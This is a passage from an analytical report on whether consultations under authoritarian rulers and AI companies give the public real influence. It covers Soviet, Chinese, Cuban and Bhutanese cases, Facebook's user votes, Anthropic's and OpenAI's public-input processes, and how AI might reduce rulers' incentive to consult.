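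The king may also have felt less secure than he looked. Hutt's *Nepal and Bhutan in 2005* examines Bhutan alongside Nepal, where King Gyanendra had seized direct control in February 2005 and an alliance of Maoist rebels and political parties was threatening the dynasty's survival. Bhutan's project began earlier, so Gyanendra's troubles can't have caused it. But a far-sighted king could have concluded that a monarchy lasts longer if it gives up power early, and the draft left the monarchy with some important powers (Hausmann 2006, *Democratization from above*). An AI controller who expected never to face a revolt would not have that reason to reform.

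### The cases and the five tests

| Case | The question concerns ends | Participants can add to the agenda | Nobody punishes dissent | People exchange reasons that can change minds | The result can change what rulers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet abortion law, 1936 | Yes, for many letter-writers | Partly | Uncertain, though newspapers printed objections | Partly, in the press | Hardly |
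| Soviet constitution, 1936 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No, except for local officials |
| Hundred Flowers, 1956–57 | Yes | Yes, until June 1957 | No | Briefly | No |
| Vietnam's constitution, 2013 | Yes | Only by petition | No | Partly | Not on party rule |
| Cuba's marriage article, 2018 | Yes | Partly | Apparently, on this subject | Yes | Yes, for four years |
| China's "feelings" clause, 2023 | Partly | Little | Apparently, for anonymous comments | On social media | Yes, on the wording |
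| Bhutan's constitution, 2005–08 | Yes | Partly | Apparently, for those invited | Yes, but the king had decided | Only in details |

In this table, cases that pass the test on ends tend to fail the test on consequences, and vice versa. In the Hundred Flowers campaign and in Vietnam, people challenged the party's right to rule but changed nothing. In China in 2023, they changed a clause, but the legislature did not need to reconsider its aims. Cuba's argument about marriage comes closest to passing both tests, since it was about how people ought to live and it led the drafters to change the text.

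### When rulers gave way

None of the communist parties asked the public whether the party should govern or whether its doctrine was true. People raised these subjects either uninvited or after an invitation so broad that the party soon withdrew it. Bhutan's king invited the public to discuss his own power, but gave them no way to reject his plan.

The number of participants seems to have made little difference. Forty-two million people discussed the Soviet constitution without substantially changing it, while about 100,000 helped remove a clause from a Chinese law. It probably mattered more that the Chinese and Cuban objectors opposed a particular provision that the leaders could drop without endangering their own position. The leaders in both countries could also still make the change at a later stage without abandoning the whole text.

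The Cuban churches had another advantage. The government wanted a convincing majority in the coming referendum, and the churches could threaten to reduce it. When a ruler holds a plebiscite to display support, a well-organised minority can gain some influence over what is put to the vote, even if the ruler is unlikely to lose.

How much the leaders cared about the provision must also have mattered. Stalin could have allowed more exceptions to the abortion ban without weakening his hold on power, and most of *Pravda*'s correspondents wanted exceptions, but he refused because he wanted births. So the question must be harmless to the ruler's power, and she must also be willing to accept an answer she doesn't prefer. This explanation can't be separated from the others with so few cases, and leaders' private preferences are hard to discover unless they wrote them down, as Stalin did in a marginal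 note.

In both Cuba and China, objectors got the rulers to remove part of a proposal. Blocking a proposal is easier than persuading a government to adopt a new aim, because people who want different things can unite against it. This is somewhat encouraging for Ord's version of the long reflection, which mainly requires delay. But Cuba's government revived its plan after only four years.

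## Does staged consultation earn legitimacy, and can it become real?

The Soviet, Chinese and Vietnamese governments consulted millions of people and gave way on very little that they cared about. They may still have won some of those people over. If a consultation that doesn't influence decisions makes a ruler look more legitimate, a ruler who wants only legitimacy doesn't need to hold a real one.

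### Hearing about a channel

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, runs websites where people can comment on draft laws. In *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits*, Truex (2017) surveyed Chinese internet users and showed these sites to some of them, chosen at random. Those who saw the sites were more satisfied with the regime and thought the government more responsive, but the effect was limited to less educated, politically excluded people. Perhaps they were impressed to find any way of reaching the legislature, while better educated people already doubted that online comments achieve much.

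The political scientist Hannah Chapman found something similar in Russia. *Direct Line* is a television show, first broadcast in 2001, in which Vladimir Putin answers questions from the public. Its organisers select the audience and the questions in advance. In *Shoring Up Autocracy*, Chapman (2021) reports two nationally representative survey experiments in which awareness of such channels of communication raised approval of Putin and made people think they had more opportunities for a voice in politics. In her book *Dialogue with the Dictator* (Chapman 2024), she argues that a ruler gains support by solving people's problems, but that the existence of the channel increases support whether or not he solves any.

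Staged consultation can earn legitimacy even among people who aren't fooled by it. *Direct Line with Vladimir Putin*, a research brief from CDDRL, a Stanford centre on democracy and development, notes that some of Chapman's interviewees seemed to know the show was staged but still found it compelling that Putin wasn't afraid to answer uncomfortable questions.

The effects were small, though, and the surveys date from 2015 and 2016, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine made Putin's rule much harsher. The Kremlin cancelled the show in 2022 without explanation. In *Who Buys In?*, a chapter of her book, Chapman also finds that awareness of these channels mainly affects people who know little about politics or already support the regime. Critics can come to think worse of the regime. So a ruler who stages a consultation may gain least among the people most likely to resist.

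Some displays of responsiveness have no measurable benefit. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a Chinese government initiative let social media users post public requests for medical help. Wei, Yao and Zhang, in *Authoritarian responsiveness and political attitudes during COVID-19*, showed people real posts and found that seeing them did not improve people's ratings of the government. The posts may have reminded readers how many people still needed help.

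All of these results depend on what people in authoritarian countries tell pollsters. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* describes earlier list experiments with conflicting results. Wenfang Tang found no sign that Chinese respondents hid their views, while Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found that they did. If everyone lied at the same rate, a randomized experiment could still detect a difference between two groups. The greater danger is that seeing a state website makes people answer more cautiously, which would look like a rise in satisfaction.

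### Using it

*Participation Disenchants* (Bogs, 2026) presents evidence from survey data and online fieldwork in China that a person's first experience of participating online lowers their belief that such participation can influence the government. After seeing how officials respond, participants conclude that the regime is less responsive than they had thought.

This is weaker evidence of causation than a randomized experiment would provide. People who complain to the government usually have a problem it hasn't solved, and that problem might have soured them even if they hadn't complained. Bogs also measured people's sense of influence rather than their support for the regime, and someone who learns that her comments have no effect could still think the country is well run.

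If Bogs is right, however, a ruler faces what he calls an "information-propaganda trade-off". She can learn more by encouraging more people to participate, but each of them may then be less convinced by her claim that she listens.

Some made-up numbers show when a hollow channel stops paying. A town of 1,000 people has a complaints website, and approval of the ruler is measured out of 100. Each resident who has only heard of the website approves of her by 2 points more, and each of the u residents who use it and get nowhere approves of her by 6 points less. The total change in approval is

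2(1,000 − u) − 6u = 2,000 − 8u.

With 100 users, she gains 1,200 points. With 250 she gains nothing, and with more than 250 she loses points. If she could make the website work well enough for users to gain 2 points like everyone else, that would add 8 points per user, or 800 points with 100 users and 3,200 with 400. So the more people use the channel, the more reason she has to make it real. If disappointed users also tell their neighbours, a hollow website would start to hurt her before it reached 250 users.

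The number of people in China who use the state's new digital channels may be large enough to matter. *Public Participation in China's State-Created ICT Spaces* (Rabe, Bondes and colleagues, 2025) found in a 2021 online survey that a surprisingly large share of respondents had used them, though people who answer online surveys may be more likely than others to use such channels.

A television show avoids most of the problem because only a few people get to ask Putin a question, while a huge audience watches him answer.

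### Real influence in Chengdu

Participatory budgeting, which began in Brazil in the late 1980s, lets residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. Wu, Mai and colleagues studied its introduction in Chengdu, a city of over 20 million people, in *A large-scale field experiment on participatory decision-making in China* (2024). Residents could propose, discuss and vote on projects for their own community. They could also call on neighbours with relevant knowledge, such as a construction worker to assess a road plan.

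The experiment covered 349 communities. The researchers sorted them into similar pairs, using features such as population and wealth, and randomly chose one of each pair to start about six months before the other. They then compared 19 of the early communities with 20 of those still waiting, using a survey of 7,851 residents.

Residents of the early communities reported more civic activity of several kinds, none of which the programme had promoted:

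| Activity | Difference in the share of residents who reported it |
|---|---|
| Volunteer work | +12.2 percentage points |
| Giving money or resources | +10.7 |
| Voting in neighbourhood committee elections | +7.0 |
| Expressing views through the media | +5.6 |
| Attending or following policy meetings | +4.7 |
| Giving blood | +2.7 (not statistically significant) |
| Expressing views to the government | +2.2 (not statistically significant) |
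| Joining authorised marches | +1.9 |
| Petitioning | −0.2 (not statistically significant) |

The researchers asked 200 other people how risky each activity was. They rated petitioning the riskiest and volunteering the safest, and safer activities generally increased more. The programme seems to have made people more active in their neighbourhoods but not much more willing to confront officials.

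It also raised their opinion of the government. Average satisfaction with the country's policies was 4.91 out of 7 in the early communities and 4.79 in the others, and people in the early communities were more likely to feel that the government cared what they thought. Yet people in the early communities wanted more improvement from the central government, averaging 1.80 on a scale from 1 (none needed) to 4 (a lot), compared with 1.61 elsewhere. Demands on local government did not change. One explanation that Wu and her co-authors consider is that residents compared a local government that now consulted them with a central government that didn't.

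Wu and colleagues suggest that local democracy may spread under authoritarian rule because it improves public goods and people's opinion of government policy more than it strengthens attitudes such as wanting to hold the government to account. Their figures only partly support this. Demands on the central government rose by about a third of a standard deviation, more than twice as much as satisfaction with policy, though the demands were mild.

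The study measured what people said they had done and followed them for only about six months. Its field partner estimated that at least 20 per cent of eligible residents took part through the mobile app, and nobody knows how many took part in person. Many of those surveyed may therefore only have heard about the programme, like the people in Truex's experiment. The communities still waiting had no such consultation, real or staged, so the comparison can't show that real influence earns a ruler more goodwill than a convincing imitation.

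### Influence or better staging?

He and Warren are concerned with legitimacy that the state can use, which is why their condition is that participants must believe they had influence. That condition looks too strict if legitimacy only means approval, since people in the Chinese and Russian experiments approved more of a government when they merely knew that it had a channel. But giving up land for a road is a much harder test of whether someone accepts the government's decision than telling a pollster that the government listens, and a person asked to give up her land has good reason to find out whether anyone read her objection.

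A ruler who needs that kind of cooperation from large numbers of people has some reason to give them real influence, but one who wants only approval can usually get it more easily by making the consultation look more convincing. Putin keeps a folder of the problems that callers raise and sometimes passes questions to regional governors on air, which makes him look helpful and shifts the blame to someone else. Fisman and colleagues describe how, during the 2023 consultation on China's "hurt feelings" clause, videos supporting it flooded Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Many looked independent but used strikingly similar language.

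The two approaches can also coexist. Chengdu's government let residents decide on local projects but gave them no influence over national policy, and the residents still became more satisfied with national policy. If this holds elsewhere, a ruler who gives people real influence over small matters can gain goodwill on large ones she never opens to discussion. This would benefit residents, but it wouldn't make value deliberation more likely.

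### How deliberation might spread

A ruler who begins with small concessions may be unable to stop there. He and Warren describe four mechanisms by which controlled deliberation could gradually make a regime more democratic:

- Deliberation tends to include more people over time, because leaders who want a policy to go smoothly have a reason to invite everyone it affects.
- People come to expect a say. A government that has granted a voice finds it hard to take back, because people start to regard it as a right rather than a favour.
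- Regular consultation becomes an institution. Leaders may set up fixed procedures to keep demands under control, and then find that the public objects if they try to abolish them.
- Discussion leads to voting. When people still disagree at the end, leaders can't plausibly claim that their own choice is the consensus. It is increasingly common, He and Warren report, for Chinese leaders to settle such cases by a vote at a public meeting, a local referendum or a vote of the local people's congress.

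The Chengdu experiment is good evidence for part of the second mechanism. Residents who gained a say over local spending soon wanted more from a level of government that the programme hadn't touched. But Bogs's findings suggest that people learn to expect less when consultation has no real influence. If both are right, changed expectations can increase influence that people already have, but can't create it where consultation is only a ritual.

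There are signs of the other mechanisms in places such as Wenling, where budget polls became regular, and Yanjin, where citizens vote on their own proposals. Leaders in these places wanted the experiments to work. It is harder to find a case where the public made leaders continue an experiment they wanted to stop.

### The civilising force of hypocrisy

The social theorist Jon Elster describes a different process, in which pretending to care about the public good forces people to behave somewhat better. He calls this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy".

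Elster (1995) points out in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* that groups pursuing their own interests tend to argue in public as if they were impartial. For example, large parties want electoral systems that favour them but talk about the country's need for stable government, while small parties argue for proportional representation in the name of democracy. Elster doesn't conclude that all such talk is fake, because nobody would gain anything by appealing to the public interest if nobody were ever moved by it.

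Having to give an impartial reason limits what a selfish speaker can ask for. She has to drop any demand she can't find a respectable argument for, and her opponents can quote her argument back at her in the next dispute. A ruler who tells the public she is funding longevity research for everyone's benefit will find it awkward to reserve the treatment for her friends, and she may keep her word just to avoid looking like a liar.

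But the same pride can make her stubborn. The delegates who wrote the American constitution in 1787 met in secret because they feared that anyone who had taken a position in public would be too vain to abandon it. Elster adds, however, that secrecy may replace discussion with bargaining based on threats. Pitseys, in *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, examines similar worries in light of Belgium's constitutional negotiations of 2010 and 2011. He accepts that publicity may encourage speakers to play to the crowd or conform, but he still defends it.

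Fear of looking hypocritical can restrain a ruler only if people are free to point out the hypocrisy. The Chinese Communist Party has spoken of making the people "masters", but critics cannot safely quote that phrase against it. Online comments on Chinese laws also give people little opportunity to expose hypocrisy. Teets (2024) describes them as short, typed reactions from individuals, visible only to the officials who receive them. Nobody else can compare the objections with the government's eventual reasons, so the officials can ignore the best arguments without embarrassment.

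### The record so far

He and Warren do not predict that deliberation will democratise China, and they say they "know of no examples" of a regime democratising through progressively institutionalised deliberation. In a 2009 presentation, they expected authoritarianism to prevail in the short term and thought that democratisation led by deliberation was one possibility for the longer term. They repeated this forecast almost unchanged in 2017.

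The absence of examples is not strong evidence that the mechanisms can't work, because few regimes have encouraged deliberation on China's scale, and China has done so for only a few decades. But China's experience since Xi Jinping took over in 2012 counts more heavily against them. The party put more pressure on dissidents, universities and public spaces, and reversed much of the earlier liberalisation, while local governments kept issuing documents on public hearings. CEIAS's *Responsive Authoritarianism in China* (2019), a review of the research, found signs that the government had become less responsive as Xi centralised power. So the third mechanism may preserve the procedures but not the influence they once gave people.

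Baogang He has also given a less hopeful account. *Giving the people a voice?*, which he wrote with Stig Thøgersen, examines the Zeguo poll and a township election in Sichuan, and describes China's consultative practices as stabilising and strengthening authoritarian rule. Chapman's book reaches a similar conclusion about Russia.

Rulers have also given people a say and then withdrawn it, as Mao did within months in the Hundred Flowers campaign. Chile's 1988 plebiscite did turn from a managed vote into a real one, but Pinochet could not falsify the result.

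### What people must be able to withhold

The French Estates General of 1789 was a consultation that escaped the ruler's control. Military overcommitment had ruined the kingdom's finances, and the king summoned the assembly mainly to raise revenue. The nobles and clergy wanted each of the three estates to have one vote, which would have let them outvote the commoners of the Third Estate. The Third Estate insisted on one vote per delegate, and won. Elster describes how the assembly turned into a general attack on privilege, and how making a constitution became a revolution.

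This shows why a ruler might be unable to end a consultation when it goes wrong, though it is not the gradual change that He and Warren have in mind. The king needed money that he could not easily get without the people he had summoned. Elster also observes that countries almost always write new constitutions after a crisis, when those in power are least able to manage alone.

He and Warren's mechanisms all depend on leaders needing people's cooperation. Leaders have a reason to include more people only as long as those people can obstruct a policy or leave, and He and Warren note that both options are widely available in China. Disappointing people's expectations matters to a ruler if those people can do something about it. Abolishing an established forum is risky if its participants can strike, protest or stop paying taxes, but otherwise it may cause only complaints. A leader who can impose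 her decision without consequences doesn't need a vote to settle a disagreement.

Loyalty seems to be a poor substitute for this kind of leverage. In Chen, Pan and Xu's experiment on Chinese county governments, threats made officials more responsive, but claiming to be a Communist Party member made no significant difference, according to Jinwen Wu's replication.

Leverage is not enough, because people also need to know whether they had any influence. If a government publishes neither the objections nor its reasons, people can't tell a sham consultation from an honest disagreement, and won't know when to withhold their cooperation. They must also be able to talk to one another, since one household refusing to pay a tax doesn't threaten the government. Separate complaint channels and closed comment boxes make it harder for people to judge their influence and to talk to one another.

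Elster's mechanism depends least on the public having something to withhold. A ruler who needs nothing from the public may still be too proud to contradict herself publicly, and members of a ruling council may hold each other to their stated reasons. But this restrains only a ruler who cares what somebody thinks of her, and even she could avoid the embarrassment by never giving reasons in public.

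A long reflection would give all these mechanisms far more time than China's forums have had. Centuries of assemblies might create habits and expectations that a few decades can't. But the people taking part would have to keep some leverage throughout, because a ruler who no longer needed them could end the reflection at any time.

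## What have technology companies' own public consultations changed?

The companies that build advanced AI are the closest thing today to the controllers this report asks about, though their position is much less secure. They already decide which values their systems follow, and the public can't vote their leaders out, but some have asked the public for advice. The first large public consultation by a technology company was not about AI.

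### Facebook's votes

In 2009 Facebook began letting users vote on changes to its terms and its rules on personal data. A vote would bind the company only if 30 per cent of users, then 60 million people, took part. In April only 0.32 per cent did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009), and about three-quarters of them preferred the company's new documents to the old ones. Facebook waived the threshold and accepted the result, which was easy because the voters had chosen what it proposed. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that Facebook also promised to lower the threshold.

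The threshold was still 30 per cent in November 2012, when Facebook proposed to abolish the votes and to share data with affiliates such as Instagram. Under the existing rules, enough critical comments forced a vote, and the Daily Dot counted more than 20,000. *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) reports the audited result of the vote, held in early December, in which 589,141 of 668,872 voters (88 per cent) wanted to keep the existing documents. About as many people had voted in 2009, but Facebook now had over a billion users, and it would have taken roughly 450 times as many voters to bind the company. Facebook adopted the changes, including the end of user votes.

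Facebook had some reason not to obey such a small group, since the voters had selected themselves and may have cared far more about privacy than other users. But under a turnout threshold, anyone who never noticed the ballot is counted as content with the company's plans. eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, thought the threshold and the one-week voting period were hard to meet. Facebook could also accept a tiny turnout when it liked the answer and reject one when it didn't. It would have learned more about what its users wanted from a random sample of a few hundred of them, like the one in Zeguo, than it did from either vote.

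The comments achieved slightly more than the vote. Schrage says they led Facebook to clarify its wording on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliates. Regulators had more leverage than voters or commenters. Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote* links an earlier vote, in June 2012, to pressure from privacy campaigners and an investigation by the Irish data protection authority. It says Facebook agreed to changes to avoid fines.

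Meta, Facebook's parent company, later tried deliberation instead. Its Community Forums, developed with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford, use Deliberative Polling, the same method as Zeguo's polls. A 2022 forum covered bullying in virtual reality, and a 2023 forum covered the principles that AI chatbots should follow. Participants heard arguments from several sides, which Facebook's voters did not have to do. But the forums are advisory, so Meta does not have to act on their conclusions even if turnout is high.

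### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to judge and correct its own answers against a written set of principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked the public to write such a set. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the participants as about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. The organisers invited them to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" on Polis, a website for large online consultations. Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own, but they couldn't reply to one another's statements.

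Anthropic then trained a new model on the public's principles, and found that people agreed with its in-house constitution in some areas and had different preferences in others. The new model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey that also covers AI governance. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the academic paper on the experiment, comes from the two organisations that ran it, so it isn't an independent assessment.

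*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that constitutions written by the public can be at least as legitimate as those written by developers. A comparison of two models' answers can't establish that. A researcher would have to ask people, including some who took no part, whether they accept the rules and why.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants chose would govern the model even for users who disagreed with them. This is a good objection, but it applies more strongly to a constitution that a company writes alone, since an even smaller group then makes the rules for everybody.

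The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a very different constitution, a long document that it says directly shapes Claude's behaviour. The opening page of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff, "several Claude models" and many other contributors as authors. It also thanks colleagues and external reviewers but does not mention a public consultation. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted fifteen external reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy.

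Anthropic asked a sample of the public to write rules for an experimental model, but relied mainly on staff, experts and its own models for the constitution it uses. It did invite outsiders to criticise the published text. In response, *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, recommended that the company tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, but Anthropic is free to ignore this advice.

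### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme began in 2023 by funding ten teams in twelve countries to experiment with ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. The company said at the time that a democratic process involves "a broadly representative group of people who exchange opinions", as quoted in CryptoRank's *OpenAI establishes Collective Alignment team to harness public insights for AI development*. In early 2024 it formed a Collective Alignment team to collect public views and build them into its products, and said it would run pilots with the funded teams' prototypes.

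The team's largest published exercise concerned the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Spec, each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

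Many of the requests raised questions of value. In one, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. *CoVal*, a later study by OpenAI researchers (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), lists the criteria that participants wrote and rated for a good answer. On balance, participants wanted the chatbot to object clearly to discrimination on moral grounds, but also to keep a neutral tone and not scold. Taking both wishes seriously means deciding how far a machine should serve the person asking and how far it should tell him he is wrong.

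The participants never discussed this with one another or saw the criteria that others had written, so the survey lacked the exchange of opinions that OpenAI had included in its own description of a democratic process.

OpenAI then had an AI model read the Spec and rank the same answers. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time, and OpenAI concluded that they largely agreed with the Spec. This is weak evidence because developers had already trained the model on data about human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it may have ranked the answers as people would without relying much on the Spec. OpenAI could have checked by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec. If people had agreed with those rankings just as often, the 80 per cent figure would have been almost no evidence of whether they agreed with OpenAI's rules.

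The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To turn them into proposals, OpenAI had an AI model suggest changes to the Spec and test whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. Separately, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher found a point that the automated method had missed, inferring from one conversation that people would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. It did not take the final versions back to the participants.

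OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, gives the text of one change that OpenAI adopted. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content", provided it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text clarified this rule by allowing political content for a broad audience on the same condition, whatever the topic or politician. Many participants also wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale individual political targeting. Many wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had better safeguards.

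OpenAI's caution about political targeting seems reasonable, because the participants judged single conversations and had no reason to consider what would happen if a campaign sent each of a million voters a different message. But OpenAI designed the survey that way. A company that asks people only about isolated cases can always object afterwards that they overlooked the wider consequences. In a discussion like Zeguo's, an expert could have explained the danger, and OpenAI would have learned whether people still wanted the change.

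OpenAI also said that it was less likely to adopt proposals that ranked higher in the Spec's order of authority. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules at the top, which neither users nor businesses can override.

### What happened next

The September 2025 version of the Spec included several improvements that came from the survey, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The notes on the October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 updates do not mention public input, but they are brief and may leave out some of the reasons for a change.

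OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that many changes to the Spec since 2024 have come from public feedback, including comment forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input. Anyone who works at OpenAI can comment on the Spec or propose a change to it, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Problems that staff notice, changes in safety policy and new products also influence the Spec.

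Employees can therefore influence the rules regularly, but the public can do so only occasionally. Anthropic also relied mainly on insiders and invited experts. Similarly, Kornreich found that China's government listened most to the people who would have to carry out its health reform. Engineers know more than the public about what a model can do. They can also resign and join a competitor, so a company has a reason to listen to them even on questions where they know no more than anyone else.

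Hitzig and her colleagues have since published the participants' criteria, about 15,000 for 986 requests. When they used these criteria to score pairs of new answers, participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time. Outsiders can use the dataset to measure how far a model departs from what the participants wanted. But the researchers point out that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's, and publishing them does not commit the company to training its models on them.

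### Why the companies asked

OpenAI says "a key goal" of the survey is to make the way it shapes its models more legitimate. This is unusually direct support for the second step of the argument about AI controllers, since an unelected organisation says it consults the public partly to gain legitimacy. Anthropic gave a related reason in 2023, saying that a few developers set the values of AI models and the public has little say in them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that public input is crucial if AI is going to shape how people work and communicate.

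The companies also wanted information. OpenAI learned which of its rules many people would dislike. A business with many customers would want to know that regardless of its views on democracy.

A company's stated reasons can constrain it even if they are insincere, as Elster describes. OpenAI has said publicly that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. Journalists and former employees can quote that statement back to the company without fear of prison, unlike critics of the Chinese Communist Party. But OpenAI asked only for "input from the public to help us shape" its defaults, so it can reject most of what people tell it without breaking its word.

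### Participation-washing

Critics call a consultation participation-washing when it makes a decision look democratic but gives the people consulted no real influence. The charge predates the current AI companies' consultations. Researchers called Facebook's 2009 vote "democracy theatre", and thought its aim was to "use the appearance of democracy and user involvement to ward off future criticism".

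*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that major AI companies have clearly explored democratic governance but that these efforts "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted". Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that a few people still make most of the important choices in AI development. They describe the stages at which the public could have a say, starting with whether to build a system for a given purpose at all and later including the choice of data, the design of the model and the goals of training. OpenAI's survey was much narrower and covered how an existing chatbot should answer people. Anthropic's participants wrote principles for training, but they had no say in whether to build the model or what else should go into it.

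Bachmann and colleagues also worry that companies will use technical arguments to override what people want. They suggest that the public should help decide how much weight its views receive, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. At OpenAI, staff decided how much weight to give the public's views, and feasibility was one of their reasons for rejecting proposals.

OpenAI published its participants' answers and admitted that an automated process may lack legitimacy. A company that only wanted to look democratic would have little reason to do either. China's government, by contrast, does not publish the comments it receives on its draft laws.

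A company is also sometimes right to reject a popular proposal. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should follow, points out that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that a legitimate process can produce bad norms. But a company could use this argument to excuse any refusal. A refusal would be more convincing if the company had said before the survey what sort of proposal it would reject, and let an outsider judge whether it had kept to that.

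Another possible defence is that these consultations are early experiments, which is how OpenAI describes its survey. This was a strong defence of Anthropic's exercise in 2023, but it is a less persuasive explanation of why Anthropic didn't hold another one before publishing a new constitution in 2026.

The charge that these consultations were only for show is partly right. They changed some things, but the changes were small and the companies chose them. None of the AI consultations described here bound the company that held it, whereas Facebook had at least set a turnout at which a vote would bind it.

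### The companies and the five tests

| Test | Facebook's vote, 2012 | Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | OpenAI's survey, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question concerns ends | Partly, since it was about who should decide | Yes, within a chatbot's behaviour | Yes, within a chatbot's behaviour |
| Participants can add to the agenda | Only by commenting | Yes, by adding rules | Little, though they could write criteria |
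| Nobody punishes dissent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People exchange reasons that can change minds | Not in the vote itself | Barely, since they couldn't reply | No, though OpenAI read their reasons |
| The result can change what the company does | Only above 30 per cent turnout | Yes for an experimental model, little for products | Yes, mostly on small points |

The companies do much better than most authoritarian governments on dissent, because a stranger who dislikes a chatbot's answer risks nothing by saying so. The companies do worst on the exchange of reasons, which would have been fairly easy to arrange, as Meta's forums and the Zeguo poll show.

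The consultations also did well at asking about ends, but only within narrow limits. They covered questions about values, such as whether a chatbot should moralise and how it should treat political persuasion. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asked these participants whether to build superintelligence, how quickly, or who should own it. Those questions are much closer to the choices that a long reflection would postpone.

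### Less secure than AI controllers

The companies depend on other people in ways that AI controllers might not. Customers can move to a rival chatbot, engineers can leave, and governments can fine a company or restrict its products. OpenAI names maintaining its "license to operate" as one of the three goals behind the Model Spec. These companies have a strong reason to seek legitimacy, yet they gave the public very little power, which suggests that controllers who needed nobody might give it even less.

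Competition can also discourage a company from consulting. A developer that delayed a model for a year of public assemblies would lose customers to one that didn't, while a controller without rivals could wait. The king of Bhutan could take years over his constitution partly because nobody was about to overthrow him. Companies can also argue, with some justification, that elected governments should decide what society aims for, but controllers who had displaced those governments could not.

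Because customers can leave, a company has a reason to find out what they want, but its customers also have less need for a vote. People living under AI controllers might have nowhere else to go, so they would need a say much more than a chatbot's customers do, but would have less power to demand one.

The companies' record may matter most as evidence of what their leaders are used to, which at present is asking a thousand people for advice and deciding for themselves which parts to take. Some of these leaders could become AI controllers, or work for them. If they had already promised to obey the results of some public deliberations, and had kept the promise when it went against their interests, their staff and the public might expect them to continue.

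## Which reasons to consult would survive advanced AI?

The AI companies asked the public for advice while customers, engineers and governments could still hurt them. An AI controller may not have to fear any of these groups. Whether she consults anyone then depends on which of a ruler's usual reasons for consulting remain once machines do most of the work and the fighting, and can predict much of what people think.

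### Predicting opinion instead of asking

Advanced AI would weaken the information motive because a ruler could guess better what the public wants and would lose less by guessing wrong. In the earlier example, a ruler was 60 per cent confident that policy A suited the public better than B. The policy that suited the public better was worth 100 to her and the other 40, so honest answers from the public were worth 24.

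Suppose she now has an AI system that correctly predicts which policy suits the public 95 per cent of the time, whichever it is. By following its predictions she gets an average of

0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 40 = 97,

so honest answers add only 3. Or suppose she has no such system, but machines do so much of the work that a policy the public dislikes costs her only 5. If she chooses A without asking, she gets

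0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 95 = 98,

and honest answers add 2.

| The ruler's situation | Average result without asking | Value of honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 76 | 24 |
| AI predicts opinion with 95% accuracy | 97 | 3 |
| A misfit costs only 5 | 98 | 2 |
| Both | 99.75 | 0.25 |

Answers from frightened people lose even more of their value. If people who want B say A half the time, and their lies are unrelated to the system's mistakes, asking the public adds 0.6 to what the ruler gets from the predictions, compared with 12 before.

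But AI would also make consultation cheaper, because software can read and summarise a million comments for very little money. If the cost of asking fell from 15 to 1, a ruler with the 95 per cent system would still gain by asking. But most of what controllers would lose in a long reflection comes from delaying their own projects, and cheaper software doesn't reduce that delay.

The 95 per cent figure is an assumption, and current systems perform less well. Researchers already use language models in place of survey respondents, a practice called silicon sampling. They give a model a description of a person and have it answer the questionnaire as that person would.

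*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that agents built from interviews predicted people's answers to a large American social survey 83 per cent as well as the same people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The figure for agents given only demographic facts was 74 per cent.

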